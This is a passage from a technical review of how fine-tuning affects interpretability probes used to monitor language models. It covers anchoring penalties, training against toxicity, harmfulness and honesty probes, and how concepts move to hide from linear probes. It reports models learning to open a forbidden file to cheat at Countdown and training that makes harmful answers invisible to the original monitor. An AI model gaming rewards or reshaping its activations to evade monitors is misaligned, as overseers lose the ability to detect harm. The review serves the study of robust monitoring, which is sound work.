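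L = L_task + λ_conf L_conf + λ_anc L_anc

The first, L_conf, discourages the adapter from writing outside the directions of the features that most affect the task loss. The second, L_anc, is the anchor, computed on the task's own inputs. The method reads each feature j as:

fⱼ(h) = max(0, wⱼ · h + bⱼ)

A feature's value is a linear probe's score with negative values set to zero, which limits how well a penalty on changes in that value can protect monitoring. If the score falls from 2 to −1, the penalty is (0 − 2)² = 4, but its gradient with respect to the model's activation is zero because a small change leaves the feature switched off. The penalty can resist the fall while the score is still positive, but it can't directly reverse it afterwards. A penalty on the original score, with negative values kept, would avoid this.

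Kowsar and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to follow instructions and tested how much general knowledge it kept, averaging over three seeds. The original model answered 61.5% of TriviaQA's factual questions correctly. Ordinary low-rank adaptation reduced this to 27.6%, while adding the two penalties kept it at 43.5%. With the penalties, instruction following also improved from 5.8 to 6.2 out of 10, though another language model judged this in a single run. Average knowledge retention improved for all six types of adapter tested, but AdaptFormer, which gained the most, dropped from 5.0 to 4.4 on instruction following.

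The choice of features mattered little in the language experiment. Anchoring 128 random features gave 43.4% on TriviaQA, almost the same as anchoring the selected ones. The average over three knowledge tests was 22.1% with random features and 22.6% with selected ones. The benefit may therefore come mostly from limiting how far activations move in general.

Selection made a clearer difference for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The next table shows results from fine-tuning it to recognise types of aircraft. "Retained ability" is its accuracy afterwards on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday images that it was not fine-tuned on. All figures are percentages averaged over three seeds.

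| Method | Aircraft accuracy | Retained ability |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank adaptation alone | 59.3 | 53.1 |
| Both penalties, selected features | 60.1 | 72.0 |
| Both penalties, random features | 59.6 | 69.2 |
| Both penalties, all features outside the task set | 60.0 | 66.4 |
| Whole-activation anchor (LDIFS) | 59.5 | 64.8 |
| Strict projection onto the task directions | 57.5 | 43.8 |

Anchoring everything preserved less than anchoring a small selection. LDIFS is the same kind of anchor that made almost no difference to emergent misalignment in the experiments by Kaczér and colleagues. The last row is a reason to be cautious about hard constraints, since forcing the whole weight change into the task directions did worse than leaving the adapter unconstrained. That projection differs from the A-GEM step in the previous section, which removes only the part of an update that harms the probe.

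The "retention probes" used by Kowsar and colleagues are held-out image sets that test what the model can do, not what a classifier can read from its activations. Their closest result to a readability finding is evidence that the anchored features matter. Across runs on three image datasets, larger shifts in these features were associated with greater loss of ability (correlations of −0.63 to −0.87). Deleting the features also lowered accuracy on untrained image sets by about 10 percentage points, while deleting random active features barely lowered it.

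This supports anchoring features as a way to limit forgetting. But the average movement of 128 general-purpose features could be small even if the one direction that a safety probe reads shifts a lot. The penalty by Peng and colleagues, described earlier, has a more relevant target because it anchors features linked to refusal, but its purpose is to keep the model refusing.

### Protecting a weight subspace without naming a concept

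In *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Jin, Ni and colleagues protect part of each weight matrix rather than particular activations. They use the singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into pairs of input and output directions and ranks the pairs by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. Let the columns of U and V be the top k output and input directions of the original matrix W₀. The penalty for each matrix is:

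λ‖Uᵀ(W − W₀)V‖²

For example, let W₀ turn (1, 0) into (3, 0) and (0, 1) into (0, 1). With k = 1, the penalty depends only on how much of the first input comes out along the first output direction. Rotating the outputs by a quarter turn reduces this amount from 3 to 0, for a penalty of 9λ. Rotating them by 10 degrees reduces it only to 2.95, for a penalty of about 0.002λ. The method therefore strongly penalises large rotations, including ones that a behaviour anchor would ignore, but barely penalises small ones that move a protected direction towards an unprotected one. The penalty also doesn't depend on where a monitored concept lies, so a probe whose direction depends mainly on weaker parts of the weights gets little protection.

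Jin and colleagues fine-tuned three models on mathematical reasoning, updating all their weights and protecting the top 768 directions. The baseline was ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same data. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.6 | 25.7 | 26.0 |
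| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.5 | 37.8 | 39.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 26.7 | 25.7 | 26.9 |

On six benchmarks outside mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.4% after fine-tuning with the penalty, 52.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 54.1% before either. Llama scored nearly the same after the two kinds of fine-tuning, at 43.4% and 43.3%. These are single figures with no spread across training seeds, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

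The penalty used 6% more GPU time and 63% more peak memory than ordinary fine-tuning. Protecting a moderate number of directions worked well, but protecting too many limited what the model could learn. To measure readability, Jin and colleagues compared the activations before and after training and found that the penalty better preserved their overall geometry. This makes probe drift less likely, but as with the 128 features, a good average doesn't guarantee that any given probe stays predictive.

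### What each experiment protected

Changes in the last column of the table below are relative to the same training without the protection, and higher loss means worse performance. None of these experiments tested L1 by applying an original safety probe unchanged to a model trained with the protection.

| Experiment | What the training protected | Monitoring level tested | Change in task performance |
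|---|---|---|---|
| Dingeto, RECAP on story models | Chosen facts in each story | L2, with 100% accuracy | Loss rose by 0.001 nats |
| Dingeto, RECAP on Pythia-160M | 64 recent words | L2, with an AUROC of 0.97–0.99 | Loss rose by 0.010 nats, possibly zero |
| Dingeto, reconstruction objective | Agreement with a rebuilt activation | L2, where new probes got worse | None in perplexity |
| Joint training with autoencoders | Whatever an autoencoder can rebuild | None, only autoencoder quality | Slightly lower loss on a toy model |
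| Chen and colleagues | Original outputs when using a frozen autoencoder | Close to L2, with new probes on its features | −1.2 to +0.7 points on MMLU with the autoencoder removed |
| Kowsar and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 128 general-purpose features | None, only general knowledge | +0.4 out of 10 with LoRA, −0.6 with AdaptFormer |
| Jin and colleagues | The top 768 directions of each weight matrix | None, only overall change in activations | +0.3 to +1.4 points in mathematics |

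## What happens to a probe whose score is also used to train the model?

A developer can train a model to lower its score on a probe for an unwanted concept, such as toxicity. This can make the probe less reliable as a monitor. The score falls if the model stops writing toxic text, but it also falls if the model keeps writing it and its activations change so that the probe no longer detects it.

### Choosing texts with a probe, or training through it

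In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz used probes in two ways on Gemma-3-1B, a small language model without safety training. They had the model reply to toxic online comments and used a separate text classifier to label each reply as toxic or not. They trained each probe on 500 labelled replies, using the layer-20 activation averaged over each reply.

The first method was preference training with DPO. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments, and the probe scored them. The lowest-scoring reply became the preferred answer, and the highest-scoring reply became the rejected one. The model then trained on these pairs without further use of the probe. For comparison, Wehner and Fritz also built pairs by ranking replies with the text classifier.

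The second method was supervised fine-tuning on the toxic comments themselves, which normally makes a model more toxic. Wehner and Fritz added a penalty to the loss:

L = L_task + λ p(h)

Here p(h) is the probe's estimated probability of toxicity. The probe stayed frozen, but the gradient passed through it into the model's activations. A penalty based on p(h) might let a developer train on unfiltered social media text without the model picking up its tone.

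In the results table, "training probes" supplied the training signal, except in the supervised run without a penalty, where they are only a comparison. "Held-out probes" were fitted to the original model and not used in training, and "refitted probes" were fitted to the trained model. Before training, 22% to 23% of replies were toxic.

| Training | Signal | Toxic replies | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, refitted probes |
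|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO | One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO | Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised | No penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised | One probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised | Ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

After training with DPO, the probes still worked, and worked better than in the run that never used a probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training the model to prefer low-scoring replies creates an incentive to keep the features the probe uses. This is a guess, and the mechanism isn't obvious, because the DPO loss contains only the chosen and rejected texts, not the probe's score.

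In the classifier run, the refitted probes did worse than old probes from the original model, although a new probe should normally fit the trained model better. Part of the reason may be that a model that rarely writes toxic replies provides few positive examples for fitting a new probe. Each condition had one training run, and Wehner and Fritz call their results noisy.

The supervised penalty hardly changed behaviour. The drop from 38% to 35% is three replies out of 100, and raising λ as far as 1,000 did not reliably do better. But the AUROC of the single probe used in training (L1) was slightly lower, by 0.03, than in the run without the penalty, while a refitted linear probe (L2) did as well as before.

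Using several probes might make it harder for training to defeat them all at once. The ten probes pointed in different directions, with an average cosine of 0.25 between them. Under DPO, using ten probes instead of one raised the AUROC of the held-out probes from 0.938 to 0.994, but under supervised training it made no clear difference. Wehner and Fritz conclude that ensembles of probes are largely unnecessary when a developer can refit the probe.

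### Attached and detached scores

The two methods differ in whether the gradient passes through the activations that the probe reads. Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes the text y, and let s(y) be the probe's score for it. The average score is the sum of π(y)s(y) over all possible texts. Both factors depend on the model's weights θ, so the product rule gives two terms, as Fel and colleagues explain:

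∇(average score) = Σ s(y) ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) ∇s(y)

The first term changes which texts the model writes. The second changes the activations a given text produces, and therefore its score. Both terms apply when the score is attached. A detached score enters training as a fixed number, which leaves only the first term.

Suppose a model can give two answers. The harmful one scores 1 and has a probability of 0.6, while the harmless one scores −2 and has a probability of 0.4. The average score is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. Training can lower this average to −1.7 in either of these ways:

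| | Probability of the harmful answer | Score, harmful | Score, harmless | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.6 | 1 | −2 | −0.2 |
| The texts change | 0.1 | 1 | −2 | −1.7 |
| The activations change | 0.6 | −0.5 | −3.5 | −1.7 |

In the last row, the model gives the harmful answer as often as before, but a monitor with a threshold of zero no longer flags it. Only an attached score directly rewards this change.

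The penalty in supervised fine-tuning is an extreme case. The text comes from a fixed dataset, so the first term is zero and the penalty can only act through the activations. With DPO, the probe's scores were used once to select the texts, and no gradient passed through the probe to the activations.

An attached gradient doesn't have to damage a probe. The readability penalties described earlier also use attached gradients, but they use labels to keep harmful and harmless texts apart.

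A developer who combines such a penalty with one that discourages harmful answers could detach the score used in the second penalty. That score would then put no direct gradient on the activations, which would avoid the conflict between the two penalties described earlier. None of the experiments in this section tested this combination.

### Frozen probes and updated probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, by Libon and colleagues, is the largest test of training through an attached score. It uses the score penalty and KL anchor described earlier, and compares frozen probes with probes trained further on stored, labelled answers after every model update.

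For harmfulness, the team used a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct without its refusal direction, and Mistral 7B Instruct, which never had safety training. Training lasted 50 updates and used either a single linear probe or a set of 16 probes on nonlinear features. A token counted as harmful if any of the 16 gave it a positive score. StrongREJECT, an automated judge, rated each answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave.

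With frozen probes, the probe loss went to zero while the StrongREJECT score stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe. The activations of harmful and harmless answers had moved together towards the safe side of the boundary. Adding the same vector to every activation is enough to do this. If the vector is −c times w, each score changes from s to

w · (h − cw) + b = s − c‖w‖²

whatever the text contains. In the runs with frozen probes, the average score of harmful answers fell below zero, so the probe stopped flagging them even though the two groups stayed separate.

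Updating the probe prevents this. If the activations for harmful and harmless answers shift together, further training the probe on the stored answers moves its boundary back between the two groups. The model's own answers then score low only if their activations resemble those of the stored harmless answers. The activations also feed the layers that choose the next word, so changing them can change what the model writes. The updated probe's direction turned by as much as 90 degrees during training.

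The updated probes greatly reduced harmful answers. Fitting a new probe from scratch after each update worked about as well as continuing from the old one. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* (2026), an ICML abstract on what appears to be an earlier version of the work, describes the same contrast between fixed and updated probes. Fel and colleagues also reproduced this contrast. On the JailbreakBench set of harmful requests, their runs with a fixed probe stalled at StrongREJECT scores of 0.53 to 0.62, while their runs with updated probes reached 0.05 to 0.07. But by then, the models trained with updated probes answered only 36% to 52% of the harmless requests in XSTest.

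A model can get a low probe score without giving a good answer. In the experiments by Libon and colleagues, at most 1% of the answers at the selected checkpoints were explicit refusals. The trained Llama model answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". Other answers looked like compliance but contained nothing usable, and many were broken text, particularly from Mistral. However, removing the refusal direction again changed the trained models' StrongREJECT scores by only −0.03 to +0.07, whereas the standard Llama model's score rose from 0.09 to 0.76.

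### Training for honesty

Libon and colleagues applied the same method to Qwen3-14B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. They trained the probes on activations from layers 20 to 35, using honest answers and answers in which the model followed an instruction to deceive. They then used 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it states when asked.

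| Training signal | Honesty on MASK |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.47 |
| One linear probe | 0.63 |
| 16 probes on nonlinear features | 0.70 |
| 16 linear probes | 0.75 |

The model kept its general abilities, and its answers stayed coherent. For example, the original Qwen followed an instruction to write an article claiming that Tyrannosaurus rex never existed, whereas the trained model pointed out that the claim was false.

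The gain is large, but these figures probably overstate it because the team used the same prompts to select the model and to measure its success. It chose the checkpoint with the highest MASK honesty among those that kept at least 95% of the original utility. For harmfulness, the team used a separate set of requests for the final test.

The team then fitted new linear probes to the trained models. The next table gives the probes' AUROC at the best layer, on new examples from the same distribution as the fitting data.

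| Model and concept | Before training | After training with one linear probe | After training with 16 nonlinear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen, honesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The concepts were nearly as readable as before. Most tests on other kinds of text gave similar results, but a few showed larger drops, such as from 0.97 to 0.91 for Mistral on the fine-tuning prompts.

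The score of 0.99 shows that a probe could still detect instructed deception after training. It is much weaker evidence about lies told under pressure, which were hard to detect even before training. On MASK, which tests for such lies, a new probe scored only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards.

### An attached score in the Countdown experiment

Fel and colleagues compared attached and detached scores in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen3.5-9B read the numbers from one file, and a second file contained the target. The researchers told the model not to open the second file and gave it only an interval containing the target. But the target was always the lowest number in the interval, so the model could learn to solve every puzzle without opening the second file.

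The task reward didn't distinguish honest solutions from cheating. A correct solution earned 1 point, or slightly less if it took extra attempts. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts that opened the forbidden file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared.

To discourage this, the team took the highest score along a "forbidden file" direction at any token in an attempt. It compared this score with those of the other 31 attempts at the same puzzle and subtracted a multiple of the difference from the reward. The team tested three versions:

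- a detached score, read from the model being trained
- an attached score, read from the same model
- a score from a separate frozen model, the larger Qwen3.6-35B, which read the text that the trained model had written

All three nearly eliminated cheating, and 96% to 98% of attempts ended in an honest solution. A random direction had no such effect. Discarding the attempts that opened the file worked in only one of three runs.

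The effect carried over to chess puzzles the model had not trained on, where a forbidden file contained the best move. The model opened the file in 30% of puzzles before the Countdown training and in at most 0.4% after training with any of the scores. Honest solutions rose from 26% to between 48% and 60% with scores from the model's own activations, and to 71% with scores from the frozen model.

An attached score looked as good as a detached one when judged by behaviour alone, but the original probe gave a different result. Fel and colleagues ran stored attempts from the base model through each trained model, so the texts and labels stayed fixed and only the activations could change. The table gives balanced accuracy after 150 updates, averaged over three runs.

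| Version | Original probe | Refitted linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.98 | – |
| Attached score | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Other variants | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |

Training with the attached score left the deployed monitor little better than guessing. Even without an attached score, the original probe lost about a tenth of its accuracy, so the probe still needs retesting when the score is detached. Because balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, a new threshold might recover some of the lost accuracy without a new probe.

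### The harmfulness re-test

Fel and colleagues then repeated Libon and colleagues' harmfulness experiment with the same models and KL anchor. They kept the original probe and measured its AUROC throughout to test whether attaching the score causes the same damage in a second setting.

Besides the attached probe loss, the experiments used a harmfulness score as the reward in reinforcement learning. Each token received credit or blame for the scores of the tokens that followed it. The score was detached, so at each update it directly affected only which texts the model wrote. The score came from a difference-of-means direction, read either from the model being trained or from a frozen copy of the original.

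Two further comparisons used StrongREJECT to judge the text, without a probe. One was DPO on pairs of more and less harmful answers, and the other was RAFT, which trains the model to imitate the least harmful of several answers. The next table gives figures for Mistral and then Llama, at checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the original utility and answered at least 80% of the safe XSTest prompts. Harm is the average StrongREJECT score on ClearHarm, a set of requests not used to choose the checkpoints.

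| Training signal | Harm | Safe prompts answered | Original probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, before training | 0.73 / 0.72 | 98% / 98% | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| DPO, text judge | 0.38 / 0.52 | 92% / 98% | 0.86 / 0.87 |
| RAFT, text judge | 0.24 / 0.69 | 94% / 90% | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| Attached probe loss, probe updated | 0.21 / 0.30 | 98% / 90% | 0.64 / 0.52 |
| Detached score, model being trained | 0.01 / 0.02 | 80% / 80% | 0.84 / 0.85 |
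| Detached score, frozen copy | 0.01 / 0.03 | 80% / 86% | 0.84 / 0.85 |

The attached loss badly damaged the original probe on both models, while the detached scores barely damaged it. The detached scores also removed much more harm, but the models trained with them refused more harmless requests. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences in this table mean little.

Two further tests give stronger evidence than the table that attachment caused the damage, because the table's rows also differ in the type of probe and the training algorithm. When the team used the same probe as a detached reward, the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86. Adding an attached loss to a method that otherwise acted only through the text lowered the AUROC by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74.

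Updating the probe didn't protect the original monitor. The drop in AUROC to about 0.6 described in the first section came from an attached loss, and it happened within 50 updates whether the training probe was fixed or updated. With the fixed probe, the order of the answers must have changed in addition to the common shift that Libon and colleagues describe, because moving every score down by the same amount would have left the AUROC at 0.87.

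Longer training made this much worse. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below harmless ones. Probes at other layers from about layer 6 upwards had also deteriorated, so switching to an old probe at a neighbouring layer would not have solved the problem.

The activation vectors also grew longer, until some passed a length limit above which the training loss excluded them. The probe loss could then be low because it no longer covered those tokens.

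As in the earlier worked example, how far the concept's direction turned was a poor sign of damage. On Mistral, the direction turned by up to 62 degrees with an attached loss and by about 50 degrees with the frozen copy, but the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84 with the frozen copy.

### Both papers are right about monitoring

Libon and colleagues report that training against probes preserves monitoring, while Fel and colleagues report that it ruins the original probe, but they tested different levels of monitoring. Libon and colleagues fitted new linear probes and reported the best layer, which is an L2 test with some of L4's freedom to change layers. Fel and colleagues applied the old probe unchanged, which is an L1 test. They also fitted a new probe at the original layer and recovered nearly all of the lost AUROC.

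The L1 result matters first for a deployed monitor. A developer who trains with an attached score should assume that the old probe has stopped working, even if harmful answers have become rare. The L2 result means the developer can repair this damage for harmful text, because the stored labels remain valid.

Repairing an honesty probe is less certain to work, because the old labels may no longer be correct. The lies that remain after training may also differ from examples of instructed deception.

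### Reading the score from a frozen copy

Detaching the score blocks its direct gradient, but the trained model's activations still change with each update. If the probe reads those activations, the same text can score lower over time. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model prevents this. The trained model writes an answer, the frozen copy processes it, and the probe reads the copy's activations. The score then depends only on the text, so training the model can lower it only by changing what the model writes.

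Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* used this arrangement to reduce hallucinations, meaning false claims that a model presents as fact, in Gemma-3-12B-IT. Some probes locate factual claims and estimate whether each is false. When they flag a claim, the model corrects or retracts it, and two more probes grade the result. Those grades are the reward in reinforcement learning, and all the reward probes read a frozen copy of the model. About 360 training steps cost roughly $2,500. Goodfire estimates that the same money would have paid for three to five steps if a language model had checked the claims through web search instead.

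The full system reduced hallucinations by 58% on 999 test prompts, but training the model accounts for only part of this. About 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Inserting corrections into the answer contributed another 35 by stopping later claims from building on earlier errors, and the corrections themselves contributed 12.5. The untrained model gained about 25 points from corrections inserted into its answers.

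Goodfire also reports that probes fitted to the original model worked equally well on the trained model. This is a favourable L1 result on a different concept, although Goodfire developed the method itself.

The strongest result of the harmfulness experiment is that attaching the score causes damage. The experiment gives less reason to prefer a frozen copy to an ordinary detached score, because both left the original probe with nearly the same AUROC. The extra benefit of a frozen copy follows from how it works, but it hardly shows up in these 50-update runs.

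A frozen copy also can't stop training from finding texts that score well for bad reasons. Fel and colleagues trained for 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama. The original probes still had AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.86, and almost no harmful answers remained. But the models became much less useful. They responded to harmful requests with long moral lectures or strings of refusal phrases, and they answered only 40% and 58% of the safe XSTest prompts. Fel and colleagues conclude that this method still needs a KL penalty or a limit on length.

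### Where a suppressed concept can go

When training suppresses a concept along one direction, the information may move, disappear or take a nonlinear form. Fel and colleagues found signs of all three across their experiments and used small models to study how information moves or becomes nonlinear.

| Outcome | What still detects the concept |
|---|---|
| It moves to another direction | A new linear probe at the same layer (L2) |
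| It takes a nonlinear form | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer (L3), or a probe at a later layer that has made the concept linear again (L4) |
| It disappears from the layer | A probe at another layer that still contains it (L4), or a separate model that examines the text (L5) |

The small models had several useful inputs and one unwanted input that also helped with the task. After a model had learned to use them all, the team deleted the direction that carried the unwanted input at one layer and continued training, which is like putting an extremely strong penalty on that direction.

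Using the unwanted input still lowered the loss because it improved the model's predictions. No gradient could pass through the deleted direction, so the model learned to encode the information along another one. This began at the first step, along the direction that already carried the useful inputs to the next layer, and a new linear probe could find the information there. The sycophancy run described earlier shows a mild version of this in a language model.

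Deleting the new direction doesn't necessarily end the process. Fel and colleagues repeatedly located the unwanted input with a linear method and deleted it again. The outcome depended on how often they did this:

- **Every 20 steps or less often:** the model rebuilt a linear representation between deletions. A linear probe could explain at least 90% of the variation in the unwanted input. Another deletion reduced accuracy to about 50%, because it also removed useful information that now shared the same direction.
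- **Every 10 steps or more often:** a linear probe could explain no more than 1.4% of the variation, while a nonlinear probe could explain 99%. Accuracy after another deletion stayed at 80%, nearly the best possible, so the model was still using the input.

A model can store a concept nonlinearly, as in the first section's example, where the concept was present when two numbers had the same sign. A later layer that combines the two numbers can still use the concept. When the team removed the later nonlinear layer from the small model, the information remained but the model could no longer use it.

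These figures come from one run, and the exact interval doesn't hold in general. In a second version with five runs, deleting every 20 steps was already frequent enough to produce the nonlinear form.

The result raises the concern that updating a linear probe after every training step, as Libon and colleagues did, might eventually favour a representation that linear probes can't read. The harmfulness runs showed little sign of this. A nonlinear probe improved on a refitted linear one by only 0.02 to 0.04, and by a similar amount in a model trained without any harm penalty. This suggests that the concept had mostly moved to a different direction that a linear probe could still read after refitting.

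The deletion experiments don't produce disappearance, so it needs a different explanation. Fel and colleagues saw it under some of the reliance penalties in the bird classifier described earlier. In those cases, a new nonlinear probe at the same layer failed along with the original.

Even if a nonlinear probe fails, the model may still contain the information. It could be spread across several tokens or layers, or take a form that the probe can't learn. Fel and colleagues don't claim that their three outcomes cover every possibility.

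## What does it cost to keep a representation readable?

Keeping a concept readable rules out some models that training could otherwise produce. If the best model for the task is one of those ruled out, task performance falls. Most of the experiments described so far found little or no loss. In Countdown, for example, the model solved almost every puzzle honestly whether or not the original probe kept working, and the retention methods mostly changed task scores by about a point in either direction. But each result comes from one method on a few tasks, and a developer also needs to know when to expect a larger loss.

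### Readability as a constraint

Let V(ε) be the lowest task loss of any model whose probe error R is at most ε above its starting value. The cost of readability is how much this exceeds the lowest task loss with no constraint (constructed):

V(ε) = min L_task(θ) subject to R(θ) ≤ R_start + ε

Cost(ε) = V(ε) − V(∞)

Fel and colleagues write their objectives in the same constrained form, but to limit a concept instead of protecting it. The cost can't be negative, because the unconstrained search includes every model that the constrained search allows.

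The multiplier λ from the training objective is the price of readability at the margin. By the envelope theorem, which also gave the gradient for a refitted probe:

dV/dε = −λ

If λ is 0.02, loosening the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.06 lowers the best achievable task loss by about 0.0002. The rule that adjusts λ during training therefore also estimates how much changing the tolerance would affect the best task loss. If λ falls to zero, the constraint doesn't raise the task loss. If λ keeps rising, meeting the tolerance either raises the task loss substantially or is impossible.

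With a fixed λ, the effect of the tolerance penalty depends on how much task loss the model would save per unit of probe error beyond the tolerance. If λ is larger than that saving, exceeding the tolerance doesn't lower the total loss. If λ is smaller, the probe's error grows until one more unit saves only λ in task loss. This is exact only when training finds the best model and each additional unit of error saves no more task loss than the one before, so it is approximate for a neural network.

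In practice, a developer compares the performance of one run with the penalty and one without it. The run with the penalty can perform better, because neither run finds the best possible model and the penalty may help training. The difference also varies with the random seed, so a loss of half a point in a single pair of runs is weak evidence of how much the penalty reduces performance.

### When should readability be free?

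Keeping a representation readable need not raise task loss when many models do the task equally well and at least one of them is readable. Rotating the whole residual stream produces such models. Suppose the best model for the task encodes the concept along a direction u, while the original probe reads along w. Some rotation turns u onto w. The rotated model gives the same outputs, so its task loss is the same, and the original probe now ranks examples as well as a probe along u did before.

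In principle, then, keeping the original probe (L1) costs no more in task loss than keeping the concept readable by a new linear probe (L2). The argument has limits:

- The alarm threshold may still need adjusting.
- A low-rank adapter can't produce an arbitrary rotation.
- With several probes, one rotation has to suit them all, and rotations preserve the angles between directions. If two concepts have moved closer together, no rotation can put both back.

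Keeping a concept readable worsens task performance when discarding the concept would improve it. One example is the reliance penalty that multiplies the output's slope by the amount of the concept. Suppose the layers above the probe are frozen, so the slope is fixed at 0.5, and the concept's values in the activation are +1 and −1. The average squared product is 0.25. Shrinking the values to +0.5 and −0.5 cuts it to 0.0625, but also halves the gap that the probe relies on. Because the slope can't change, training can lower this penalty only by making the concept harder to read.

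If a layer can carry only a limited amount of information, keeping the concept readable also leaves less capacity for the task.

### A layer with limited room

In a constructed example, a layer has to carry two signals, the answer to the task with strength a and the monitored concept with strength b. Normalisation fixes the length of the activations that the next block receives, so strengthening one signal weakens the other. Here a² + b² = 4, and each signal has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.

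The task has two equally likely answers, coded as +1 and −1. The later layers receive *a* times the answer plus noise and predict the answer from the sign, so they are right with probability Φ(*a*). The concept's two groups have averages of +*b* and −*b*, so a probe's AUROC is Φ(√2·*b*).

The price in the last column is the number of points of task accuracy lost for one more point of AUROC:

λ = b φ(a) / [√2 a φ(√2·b)]

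where φ is the standard normal density.

| b | a | Task accuracy | Concept AUROC | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.977 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1.96 | 0.975 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 1.83 | 0.967 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| 1.2 | 1.60 | 0.945 | 0.955 | 0.62 |
| 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.921 | 0.977 | 1.92 |

Raising the probe's AUROC from 0.50 to 0.87 lowers accuracy by about 1 point, and raising it further to 0.977 lowers accuracy by another 4.5 points. A developer who insists on a nearly perfect probe could therefore lose several times as much accuracy as one who accepts a good one.

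The loss in task accuracy also depends heavily on how much room the representation has. If a² + b² is 16 instead of 4, dividing it equally between the task and the concept gives a task accuracy of 0.998, only 0.2 percentage points below the accuracy with no concept signal. Large language models have thousands of numbers in each activation, so a single concept probably takes up little of the room. Hundreds of concepts might take up more, which could partly explain why Dingeto's runs with 512 words lost more performance than those with 64.

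### Waterbirds: how accuracy and the probe can compete

Fel and colleagues compared several reliance penalties on the same bird photographs, measuring both accuracy and the original background probe. They trained on 2,066 birds and tested on 256 others, each shown against both land and water. The results are averages over three seeds, and "accuracy" below means accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

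The most accurate penalties at the last layer, at up to 97.7%, ruined the original probe. Three others kept it working: the slope penalty, a version that averages the slope over noisy copies of the activation, and one that penalises the change in output when noise shifts the activation along the background direction.

Keeping the probe at the last layer therefore cost at most 4.7 points, since even the least accurate penalty reached 93%.

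This conflict disappeared when the penalties acted at block 9, an intermediate layer. All of them kept the original probe at 0.98 to 1.0. Accuracy ranged from 85.9%, with the penalty that multiplies the slope by the amount of background in the activation, to 93.8%, with a shuffle penalty that swaps in the amount of background from another image and penalises any change in the output. A plausible reason is that later blocks could learn to ignore the background, which left less need to erase it.

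The best block-9 result is still 3.9 points below the best last-layer result, but the two come from different probes, since each probe read the layer where the penalty was applied. A developer with a probe at block 9 would choose the shuffle penalty and lose nothing by keeping the probe, at least compared with the other penalties at that layer.

Changing the gradient can remove some of the conflict. Training can lower the product penalty by erasing the background from the activation, so Fel and colleagues scaled down the part of the gradient that drives this erasure. When that part was below a critical strength, the background stayed as readable as after ordinary training. Above that strength, training abruptly switched to removing what the original probe read. The critical strength was lower when the overall penalty was larger, so raising λ to improve behaviour may suddenly stop the probe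 from working.

Accuracy also depends on which direction is penalised. With the image model frozen, penalising reliance along the difference-of-means direction gave about 90% accuracy, compared with about 80% for a logistic probe's direction. The probe's direction is the one that best separates the groups, and it may tilt away from directions where activations vary for other reasons. The difference of means follows how activations move when the background changes, which matters more for controlling reliance. Using one vector both to monitor a concept and to limit reliance on it can therefore lower accuracy by about 10 points because of the choice of direction, separately from any effect of keeping the representation readable.

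### When a readability loss improves the task

Training a model to make a representation readable can also help it learn. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, tested this with small recurrent networks that had to steer a hidden finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that each new symbol moves from one state to another. In one family of tasks, the symbols are binary digits and the state is the remainder when the number they form so far is divided by k.

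The network chooses about half of the digits and the environment picks the rest at random. The network receives every digit as input but never the state, and it earns a reward of 1 only if the final number is divisible by k. To do well, it has to keep track of the remainder. Allchin trained some networks on this reward alone and others with an added loss for predicting the true state at every step. The added loss works like the trained heads in RECAP.

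In the table, a reward of 1.0 matches the best possible play. The last column compares the two kinds of network by how much better than guessing a linear probe predicted the state.

| k | Reward without the state loss | Change in reward with it | Readability without it, as a share of readability with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | −0.01 | 83% |
| 3 | 0.94 | +0.03 | 99% |
| 5 | 0.72 | +0.26 | 52% |
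| 7 | 0.65 | +0.36 | 61% |
| 9 | 0.75 | +0.25 | 55% |
| 11 | 0.46 | +0.43 | 31% |

The state loss helped a great deal when ordinary training didn't work, but otherwise made little difference. Results varied widely across the five seeds for each task. Without the state loss, the 95% interval for the reward at k = 5 runs from 0.47 to 0.97.

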